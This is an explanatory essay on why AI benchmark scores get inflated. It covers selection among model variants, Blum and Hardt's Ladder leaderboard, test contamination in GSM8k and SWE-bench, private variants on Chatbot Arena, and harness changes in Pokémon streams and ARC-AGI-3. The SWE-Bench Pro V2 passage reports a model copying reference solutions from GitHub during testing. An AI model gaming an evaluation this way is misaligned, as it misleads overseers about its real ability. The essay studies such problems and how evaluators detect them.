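The inflation grows slowly with the number of variants, reaching about 7 points with 1,000 of them. Quadrupling the number of questions would halve it. Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing the highest scorer usually yields some real improvement. If true accuracy and chance error each had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across variants, the winner would appear about 6.3 points better than the average variant but would really be about 3.2 points better, so the developers would overstate its advantage by a factor of two.

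The figure of 4.5 points is too high for most benchmarks, because the variants answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. If the 500 questions happen to be easy, all 27 scores rise together, which gives no variant an edge over the others. Only the questions on which the variants disagree can separate them. If ρ is the correlation between two variants' results on a question, selection inflates the best score by about

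4.5 × √(1 − ρ) points.

If two variants each answer half the questions correctly, and they are both right or both wrong on 90% of the questions, their correlation is 0.8 and the inflation is 2 points. If they are both right or both wrong on 75% of the questions, the inflation is 3.2 points.

### Using one score to design the next variant

All 27 variants in the example existed before anyone saw a score. Developers usually work in sequence, and each score influences what they build next, which can inflate scores far more. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs only one such step. The attacker submits many randomly filled answer sheets and keeps those that score above half. The attacker then submits a final sheet that answers each question the way most of the kept sheets did.

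If 500 answer sheets were filled in at random for a test of 500 yes-or-no questions, the best sheet would score about 57%. A majority vote of the 250 or so sheets that beat 50% would score about 71%, because each of those sheets is right slightly more often than wrong on these questions and the vote combines their small advantages. On new questions, the combined sheet would still score about 50%.

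Ordinary statistics does not cover this case. If developers fix k models before seeing any results, *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the probability that any of their scores on n questions is off by more than ε to at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n).

Because k stands outside the exponential, a laboratory that doubles the number of models needs only about 140 more questions to keep every score within 5 points with the same confidence. But the inequality assumes that nobody chose the models by looking at these questions. Under the attack, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n), so doubling the number of submissions requires twice as many questions to keep the error the same.

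In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues studied how accurately one sample can answer a long series of questions when each question may depend on earlier answers. This problem is called *adaptive data analysis*. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a reusable test set. Analysts may use the training data freely, but they can access the test set only through an algorithm that checks their hypotheses against it. The guarantee that the results stay accurate depends on the whole exchange between analyst and algorithm having a short description. If only a few different exchanges are possible, the analyst can end up with only one of a few models, and Hoeffding's inequality can bound the error for all of them at once.

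### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt applied this idea to competitions such as those on Kaggle, a website where teams submit predictions and a public leaderboard ranks them. Under a standard assumption, no efficient method can provide accurate scores for many more than n² adaptively chosen submissions. But a leaderboard only needs an accurate score for the best submission so far, which is much easier to provide.

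Their algorithm, the Ladder, works with error rates, so lower is better. The organizer picks a margin η, and the algorithm then handles each submission as follows:

1. It computes the submission's error rate on the hidden test set.
2. If that rate is lower than the published record by more than η, it rounds the rate to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as the new record.
3. Otherwise it publishes the old record again.

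Here is an invented sequence with a margin of 2 points:

| Submission | Error on the hidden test | Must be below | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | (no record yet) | 50% |
| 2 | 48.9% | 48% | 50% |
| 3 | 46.3% | 48% | 46% |
| 4 | 45.1% | 44% | 46% |
| 5 | 49.0% | 44% | 46% |

The developer cannot tell that submission 4 did slightly better than the record or that submission 5 did worse, so the feedback provides very little information for the boosting attack. With a margin of 2 points, the published figure can fall only about 50 times, no matter how many submissions there are, and the developer learns only when it fell and by how much.

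Blum and Hardt prove that, with a well-chosen margin, the Ladder's largest error is on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. This error depends on k only through its logarithm, whereas the error of an ordinary leaderboard under attack grows with the square root of k. They also show that no method can reduce the largest error below the order of √(log k / n).

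The margin has to be large enough to limit leaked information but small enough to show real progress, so a second version of the algorithm sets it from the data. This version compares the new submission with the record holder question by question and requires an improvement of one standard error of the difference. The requirement is lenient, roughly a 15% significance level, and Blum and Hardt present it as a rule of thumb.

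They first tested this version with the boosting attack on 4,000 hidden labels. An ordinary leaderboard that gave scores to five decimal places became strongly biased, while the Ladder's score stayed within the range expected by chance. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had, and the only change in the private leaderboard's top ten was a swap between sixth and eighth place. Kaggle's own leaderboard had hardly overfitted in that competition, so the replay shows only that the Ladder barely changes rankings in ordinary use. The evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from the artificial attack.

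### Why scores fall on a new test

The obvious way to look for inflation is to write a new test and see whether scores drop. But a drop can have several causes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, divide it into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − accuracy on the old kind of question) + (accuracy on the old kind − accuracy on the new kind) + (accuracy on the new kind − new score).

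The first bracket is the *adaptivity gap*. It includes the effects of selection by developers and whatever the model gained by training on the test questions themselves. Either can inflate a score without the other. A laboratory that keeps every question out of its training data can still choose among variants by their scores, and a model that has memorized the answers will score too high the first time anyone tests it. The second bracket is the difference in difficulty between the two tests, and the third is ordinary sampling error.

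Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. They drew new images from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test. The new ImageNet test had 10,000 images, which kept sampling error to about one point.

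Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones on the new ImageNet test. If developers' selection of models by test score had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most, because they followed more rounds of tuning on the same images. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% on the old test to 44.0% on the new one, while the best recent model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Its lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. The order of the models barely changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one.

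The difficulty of the images looked like the better explanation. The researchers knew what share of paid workers had agreed with each image's label, and they assembled three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled images. Accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points on the version with 73% average agreement. It fell by 3.2 points at 85% agreement and rose by 2.1 points at 93%.

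The version with 73% was supposed to match the original test. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) argues that the matching may have gone wrong because an image's agreement rate can't be measured exactly with a limited number of workers. In another case of the winner's curse, an image that happened to get a few generous votes looks easier than it is, so picking images by their measured rates can bring in harder ones than intended.

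The ImageNet result doesn't rule out one kind of overfitting. If tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the ranking and the slope would be the same. Ruling that out requires a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first, which Kaggle competitions have. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

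With language models, test questions can also end up in the training data, because developers train the models on text from all over the internet. GSM8k is a widely used set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from any language model, and called the new set GSM1k.

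The researchers did more than most to rule out a difference in difficulty between the old and new problems. Annotators who saw four old problems and a new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, could not have seen GSM8k because they were trained only on data from before 2021, and they did about equally well on both sets.

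Once difficulty is ruled out as an explanation, the remaining drops are stronger evidence of overfitting. The largest drops on the new problems were 8 points, and several model families, notably Phi and Mistral, did worse on them at almost every size. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the overfitted models could do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

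Zhang and colleagues then tested whether memorization caused the drops. They measured the probability each model gave the text of the GSM8k test, on the assumption that a model gives higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that gave the text higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfitted models gave the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose training data is public and contains a few of the test problems, hardly dropped at all. Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked questions are only part of the explanation. They suggest that developers may also have chosen among saved versions of a model by their benchmark scores, or collected training data that resembled the test. Their experiment cannot measure how much each of these contributed.

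### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Outsiders rarely learn how many variants a company tried before a release, but some counts are known for Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings with a method closely related to Elo. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on about two million of these contests and found that the site let some companies test unreleased variants under invented names and publish only the rating of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

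Shared questions do little to limit the inflation here, because each variant meets different users with different questions, so its luck is largely independent of the other variants' luck. To see how large that luck can be, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

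The ratings of the identical copies had 95% intervals of roughly ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11, so the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points above its true level. This is only a rough guide to Meta's case, because its variants presumably differed in quality and may have received different numbers of votes. Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage, but their paper gives two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. The experiment with identical copies is better evidence, but it was small, and many of the researchers, as they acknowledge, worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

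Private testing also gave companies more data, because those that entered more variants collected more of the users' questions. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The models had really learned something, but it helped little on other tests. Singh and colleagues recommend, among other things, publishing every variant's score and limiting how many a company may test at once. Collecting fresh votes for the chosen variant after release would also remove the luck from its rating, though not the benefit of the extra data.

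### Coding benchmarks in 2026

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks drawn from bug reports in public Python projects. The model receives the report and the code, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI curated the set in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

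One problem was faulty tests. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), which is 16% of the benchmark. If none of those 82 tasks could be passed honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

The other flaw was memorization. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the report for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter that the task description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning included the possibility that a later version of the software had added it. The two flaws therefore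 interact, because a model that remembers the answer has an advantage when a test requires something that the task does not state.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many points models gain from having seen a task before by disguising the tasks. They reworded the reports, renamed files and functions, and reordered and rewrote parts of the code without changing how the programs behaved. The success rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming lowered the scores most, and rewording the reports had almost no effect.

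To check whether the disguise simply made the tasks harder, the researchers disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, which the model could not have trained on. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is the right kind of control, but the sample is small. On the older tasks, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer with the disguise, and a quarter of 19 is only about five tasks. The disguise also removes some legitimate help. A programmer who knows a project well finds bugs in it faster, and would also struggle if somebody renamed all the files. The drop on the older tasks therefore measures reliance on familiar code, which includes more than memorized fixes.

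Some developers try to correct for memorization. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces another coding benchmark, Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorization and excluding suspicious ones from the headline scores. *SWE Atlas* checked its own tasks by comparing models' fixes with the reference fixes and found no cluster of near-identical ones. This check can catch copying, but not the milder kind of help that GPT-5.2 seems to have had.

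OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an audit then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and that the company withdrew its recommendation. Some hidden tests lowered scores by rejecting correct fixes, while others raised them by accepting incomplete fixes.

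Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. They also found that some agents looked up answers during the test, a problem separate from the causes discussed so far. With internet access, one leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The revised benchmark cuts off internet access and grades every fix in a clean copy of the project.

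Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. At that accuracy the standard error is only about 0.3 points, which leaves almost no room for an inflated lead at the top. But the tasks still come from public projects, and repairing the tests cannot remove what a model learned about those projects in training. The 99.4% is also not comparable with the earlier 80.3%, because the tasks, grading and internet access all changed along with the models.

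### When reuse does little harm

In theory, a few hundred submissions can make a test set unreliable, but ImageNet's ranking of models stayed almost intact through a decade of competition. Blum and Hardt offer the explanation that researchers are in effect running the Ladder algorithm by hand if they use a test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best.

Other features of ordinary research also limit this inflation. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers resemble each other closely, which makes a test set last longer because of the shared errors described earlier. Progress is still possible, since two models that agree on 85% of images can differ by up to 15 points in accuracy. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) identifies the number of possible answers as another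 factor. A random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 categories is almost never right, so each score gives the boosting attack much less information than it would with yes-or-no questions. The original ImageNet test also had 50,000 images, so its standard error is a tenth of a 500-question benchmark's at the same accuracy.

The most direct test of this more relaxed view is *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and text benchmarks. In each run they trained 30 versions of a model with randomly chosen settings, then picked one by its score on separate validation data and another by its score on the test. Picking by test score inflated scores on every benchmark, but the inflation was usually smaller than the variation from other sources, such as how the data was split. When they tuned all the models on the test, the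 ranking hardly changed.

Two conditions limit this finding. The settings were drawn at random, so nobody used one score to design the next version, and the experiment provides little evidence about developers who do. The finding is also reassuring only if everyone tunes in the same way. Fregonara and colleagues stress that it is unfair to compare a model tuned on the test with one that was not, and the same holds for two releases of one system. If the January release came from a single training run and the June release was the best of 27, part of the gain between them is luck, even if competitors' rankings would stay the same. Claims that a system has improved are nearly always based on comparing two of its releases. Developers can also study the questions a system got wrong and fix only those, which goes beyond selecting the highest-scoring version and leaves its own traces.

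The explanation that researchers imitate the Ladder is weaker for benchmarks that report many scores at once. With a single ranking, a submission reveals something new only when it sets a record. With ten tasks that can be weighted freely, many submissions can each be the best under some weighting. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that, in the worst case, the number of test questions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k, if the number of criteria is fixed, but with √k once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k. For a million submissions, ignoring constants, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000.

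Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real collections of language-model tests. Each submission was a simple program that sent each question to one of two language models at random, and a majority vote combined the submissions at the end. The attack aimed to produce a false winner, a system that ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. It did so in 95% of trials on average when the leaderboard showed task scores for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. When the leaderboard showed only new overall records, the rate was 49%, and on one benchmark it was under 1%. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, more than an honest team would normally make, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development produces false winners.

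A laboratory can score its best variant more fairly by choosing it on one set of questions and scoring it on another. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes repeating this over many different splits of the questions and averaging the results. This corrects for the final choice among variants, but it does not correct for earlier rounds of testing, in which scores on all of the questions had already influenced how people designed the variants.

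## How can fixes made between runs and releases be detected?

A lab that releases the luckiest of 27 variants overstates the model's score without having fixed anything. Developers also make real fixes between attempts, and people who see only the attempts tend to credit the model with the improvement.

### Two language models play Pokémon

In 2025, two language models played old Pokémon games on the streaming site Twitch. In these games, the player explores towns and caves, trains creatures, and finally fights a group of opponents called the Elite Four. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, ran the Claude stream, which inspired Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, to start one with Google's Gemini. At the time of that comparison, Gemini had taken about 68,000 actions and Claude about 215,000, so Gemini looked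 like a much better player.

Gemini and Claude worked from different information. Both read the game's screens poorly, but *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* points out that Gemini's harness gave it more detailed text labels and a map written out as text. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, quoted in Breunig (2025), *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*, acknowledges that the model "struggled to utilize the raw pixels" of the screen. The harness therefore took text directly from the game's memory and gave it to the model.

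Gemini could also hand difficult parts of the game to two helpers, as The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* describes. One planned routes and the other solved boulder-pushing puzzles. Both were copies of Gemini, so the model did the reasoning, but somebody had to notice that it needed help with these tasks.

Zhang was still changing the harness while the first playthrough was under way. His interventions included the following:

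- He limited Gemini's use of items that let a player escape from a cave.
- He corrected glitches.
- He revised the prompt many times, down to advice on crossing water during a long journey.
- He told Gemini to speak to a certain character twice to get a key, because of a bug in the game.

On the stream's information page, Zhang argued that this wasn't cheating, since the framework was still in development, and said that he gave no walkthroughs. Both points seem fair, but they don't settle who deserves credit for finishing the game. Because a run, as defined earlier, takes place under fixed conditions, the first playthrough was a series of shorter runs, each starting from the previous run's saved game. The playthrough doesn't show that any single version of the harness could have finished the game, because a change that helped in the last cave might have caused trouble in the first.

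Zhang reset the game on 22 May 2025 and wiped Gemini's memory. The archived information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), presents the new playthrough as a clean test of the earlier improvements, with no intervention unless a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck. But the page is inconsistent about what changed. It mentions "minor harness improvements" since an aborted attempt and then rules out any changes to prompts or tooling, though the second statement may refer only to the period after the reset.

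Google's technical report uses both playthroughs as a case study. Gemini took 813 hours to finish the first and 406.5 hours to finish the second. The headline of PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon* mentions the more than 800 hours Gemini needed to beat the Elite Four. Gemini started the second playthrough with an empty memory, so nothing it had learned in the first could have saved it time. The saving must have come from changes to Zhang's harness, any update to the model, or luck, and one playthrough of each kind isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

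Zhang's project later finished two more Pokémon games, Crystal and a hard version of Yellow. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) then automated the work Zhang had been doing by hand. A model reads the record of play and revises the harness during one uninterrupted playthrough. The resulting agent progressed through two Pokémon games about as efficiently as one with a hand-built harness.

By July 2026 a model could also manage without text from the game's memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed with a harness that supplied only images. This is good evidence that models now read such screens far better, but weaker evidence about how much better they play, because the game, the company and the rest of the harness all differed from Zhang's.

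### The harness rules for ARC-AGI-3

The Pokémon streams began as entertainment and had no set rules, but the ARC Prize Foundation did set rules for its puzzle games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes two kinds of human preparation that the foundation wanted to exclude. In *task-specific overfitting*, somebody who knows the public games trains a model on them or writes a harness for them. To demonstrate the extreme case, the foundation published a harness that replays human moves and scores 100% on all 25 public games. In *domain-specific overfitting*, developers prepare for this type of game in general, for example by training on thousands of similar games.

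Official scores therefore came from the *semi-private set*, 55 games that are hidden from the public but pass through AI companies' servers during testing. Every model received the same short prompt and no tools.

Each level's score compares the number of moves a typical successful human needed, h, with the number the AI needed, a:

score = min(1.15, h/a)².

The score is the square of the ratio of human moves to AI moves, so an AI that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25%. A harness that halves the AI's moves can therefore quadruple its score, which can make modest help look like a large improvement.

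In the harness test described earlier, the foundation's two example games show that a hand-built harness transferred to one unfamiliar game and failed on another. This is a weaker result than the foundation's conclusion that success on games the builders knew does not carry over to games they had not seen. The builders had targeted three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and neither example is among them.

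Later systems transferred better. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens in the game, and uses it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% under official conditions. The higher score is inflated because the researchers reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result. They also used games that anyone can study.

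The foundation's annual competition is a fairer test because it runs entries on hidden games without internet access. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its mid-year prize to Tufa Labs for a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, in a setup similar to the harness in that example. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same team won the final with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which reached 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files as they play. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than any single component.

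When the benchmark appeared in March, the best leading model scored 0.5% under official conditions. So hand-built systems can do well on games their makers have never seen, provided the makers prepared for that kind of game. The foundation wants to keep such domain-specific preparation off its official leaderboard, and the resulting scores are weak evidence of how the same systems would handle a different kind of task.

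OpenAI also challenged the rules in July 2026. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarized old history, as its own products do. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, though OpenAI had not changed the model or written anything specifically for the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation replied that uniform settings keep comparisons between companies fair.

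ARC Prize has since decided to publish both kinds of score. The *Standard harness* is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The *Provider Adapter* uses the company's own methods of preserving reasoning and summarizing history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter.

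The table shows the scores on the semi-private games. Faisal is the source for the Standard figures of the three newest models.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT and Gemini models got their highest scores with the adapter, while ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable's highest score without naming the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first in one column and Fable in the other.

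News reports soon mixed results from the two conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still about eight times Sol's score, but more than a third of the advertised difference came from the change of harness.

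### Assistants that change under the same name

Pokémon harnesses and puzzle benchmarks leave at least some public trace. But a company that runs an assistant on its own servers can change the weights, hidden instructions or tools overnight without changing the product's name. Some companies date their versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier set of static puzzles, in September 2026, and a version labelled 1017 scored 78.1% in October. Without the label, an evaluator might have attributed the gain to chance or to the assistant learning from its users. Chance may still explain part of it, because the foundation tests each version only once.

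The economist Gary Smith and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have long suspected that developers patch widely shared failures one at a time. A critic publishes an absurd answer, readers try the question themselves, and some weeks later the assistant gets it right although it understands no more than before. Training on users' prompts could plausibly produce such fixes. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions better, creating InstructGPT in 2022, it hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and many of the prompts came from people who had used its models online. A question that critics kept typing in could therefore end up in the training data without anyone writing a special rule for it.

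An answer can also improve when nobody has changed the system, because assistants usually generate their wording partly at random. Suppose an assistant answers each of ten trick questions correctly 70% of the time, and a critic publishes the three it got wrong. Readers who try those three again on the same system should expect about two correct answers. A before-and-after pair of screenshots is therefore weak evidence of a fix.

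The usual reply to Smith and Marcus is that later models also solve fresh variants of the old failures. The strongest models in the GSM1k experiment did about as well on newly written arithmetic problems as on well-known ones. ARC-AGI-3 provides more recent evidence. In May 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failing at its games. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives their scores as 0.43% and 0.18%. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on games that OpenAI's staff were not supposed to have seen, so they could hardly have patched the answers one by one.

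They could have trained the model on similar games, though. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it reports that Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour code in its reasoning when the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. A developer can do this kind of training by having a model invent new puzzles, checking its solutions automatically, training it on the successful reasoning, and repeating this millions of times.

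Some models also do far better on the older benchmark than on the newer one. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 78.1% of ARC-AGI-2 but scored 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Its developers may have prepared for ARC-AGI-2, which had been well known for longer, or ARC-AGI-3 may simply be harder for a model of that size.

Patching single answers can't explain much of the leading models' progress. Training aimed at whole categories of publicized failure is a more plausible explanation, but testing with fresh variants is a poor way to detect it, because such training does improve a model's performance on them.

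### Ways to find a fix

To *pin* a version, an evaluator records exactly what was tested, including the model's dated name, every setting, the full prompt and the harness code, and keeps all the raw answers. If the weights are public, the evaluator also saves a copy. Later testers can then tell whether they have the same system. If the model runs on a company's servers, the evaluator cannot see tools or instructions behind the interface and has to rely on the company's honesty. Pinning also cannot reveal anything people did before the first recorded version.

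Once there is an archive, evaluators can run the old and new versions several times each on the new test. Using the same test removes differences between tests, and repeating the runs shows how much luck affects the answers. Evaluators can't do this if the company has withdrawn the old version, and the choice of harness can still distort the result, as the two settings did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison measures how much better the new version is, but not whether developers or the system itself made the improvement.

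In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou could compare GPT-4's March and June versions because OpenAI offered both under dated names. They asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither could do the task. The researchers had pinned the versions properly, but because they tested only primes, a change in the model's usual answer looked like a lost ability.

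To *vary a known failure*, an evaluator writes down what the question requires, then writes perhaps twenty new questions that require the same thing with different names, numbers and wording. Some should look like the original but have a different answer. If the original is a puzzle about ferrying animals across a river in a small boat, one variant might provide a boat big enough for all of them. People should also try the questions, to check that the variants are no harder than the original. Both versions of the assistant then answer the original and the variants. If success on the original rises from 10% to 95% while success on the variants rises from 10% to 30%, most of the gain is specific to the published question. If success on the variants rises to 90%, the gain is not just a patch to the published question's answer. This test can't detect training on the whole category of question,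 and badly written variants can make a general improvement look like a patch.

*Comparing publicized with unpublicized failures* gets closer to what Smith and Marcus suspect. It would work like this:

1. Collect 200 failures of the current version, and ask each question many times to find how often the version really fails.
2. Publish a random 100 of them as widely as possible and keep the other 100 secret.
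3. After the next release, test the new version on all 200.
4. Subtract the gain on the secret failures from the gain on the published ones.

In an invented result, the old version answers 20% of both groups correctly. The new one answers 80% of the published group and 60% of the secret group. The effect of publicity is then

(80 − 20) − (60 − 20) = 20 points,

with a standard error of about 6. The other 40 points of the gain on the published failures would presumably have come anyway. The random split matters, because critics normally publish the funniest failures, which may also be the easiest to fix. It also deals with the bad luck that made some answers fail in the first place, since that affects both groups equally.

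This method misses any fix broad enough to help with the secret failures too. Keeping them secret is also difficult, because every test sends them to the company that might want to fix them. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to retain its hidden games, but acknowledges that some leakage is still possible. It also monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores to detect overfitting. Interpreting that gap requires knowing which set is harder, and ARC Prize's documents differ on how hard the public games are relative to the hidden ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while the current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which could mean that the public set is easier for models or that OpenAI's training had somehow covered it.

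The Pokémon streams mostly needed an *intervention log*. Each entry would record the time, the person, the exact change, the reason for it and the state of the game just before. The log would also include restarts, hints and failed attempts, because readers would judge a success on the fifth try differently if they knew about the other four. It would have shown what "minor harness improvements" meant and which badges Gemini won before Zhang added a given tool. Stockfish's public record of patches serves this purpose for chess, and the replays and open configurations that ARC Prize publishes partly serve it for puzzle games.

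A log's completeness depends on what its keepers record, and a company's log would have to include changes to training data as well as to the harness. Even a perfect record of Zhang's changes would not show how many of the 406.5 hours saved came from the route planner. Measuring that would require having Gemini play again without the planner.

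## Which experiments can divide the credit between people and system?

A replay without the route planner would be an *ablation*, an experiment in which evaluators remove one component and measure the system again. Other experiments establish more but require more resources, and even the most thorough can leave some credit that is hard to assign to either the people or the system.

An invented coding agent scores 40 on a held-out test in January and 66 in June. In between, its developers gave it a new search tool and a clearer prompt. The agent also built up a file of notes from its own work, which nobody edited. The developers kept a copy of every component, so evaluators can also test two versions that nobody released:

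| | Without the agent's notes | With the agent's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the developers' changes | 40 | 46 |
| With the developers' changes | 52 | 66 |

### Before-and-after comparisons and ablations

An evaluator who has only the January and June versions can run both on the same test and find a gain of 26 points, but the two scores would fit any division of that gain between people and the system.

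An appendix of *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* applies the same reasoning to agents that revise their own improvers. A better improver, a bigger budget or a better starting point could each produce a stronger final agent, so comparing two improvers requires the same starting states, resources and evaluation conditions.

Ablation needs a system that still works with a part missing. Removing the notes from the June agent lowers its score from 66 to 52, a loss of 14 points. Removing the developers' changes instead lowers it to 46, a loss of 20. Each figure correctly measures what the June agent would lose without that part. But the losses add up to 34 points, and the agent gained only 26, so they cannot both be shares of the gain.

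Published ablations have the same problem. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) removed five components of a web-browsing agent one at a time, and the losses add up to 25.7 points, although the total gap was only 13.6. Removing parts one at a time can also give them too little credit. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) points out that when two parts do the same job, this method gives both zero credit, even though the system needs one of them. This would happen if the developers had put into the prompt exactly what the agent had written in its notes.

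Evaluators can also test each change by adding it alone to the old version. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) did this with the edits that two automatic optimizers had made to a navigation agent. The full sets of edits had raised the agent's success rate by 5.6 and 6.6 points. One edit from each set, added alone, raised it by 5.7 and 5.2 points respectively, and the other edits changed it by between −3.6 and +0.3 points. The optimizers' own accounting had not separated the useful edits from the others, so a system's explanation of its improvement is weak evidence about what caused it.

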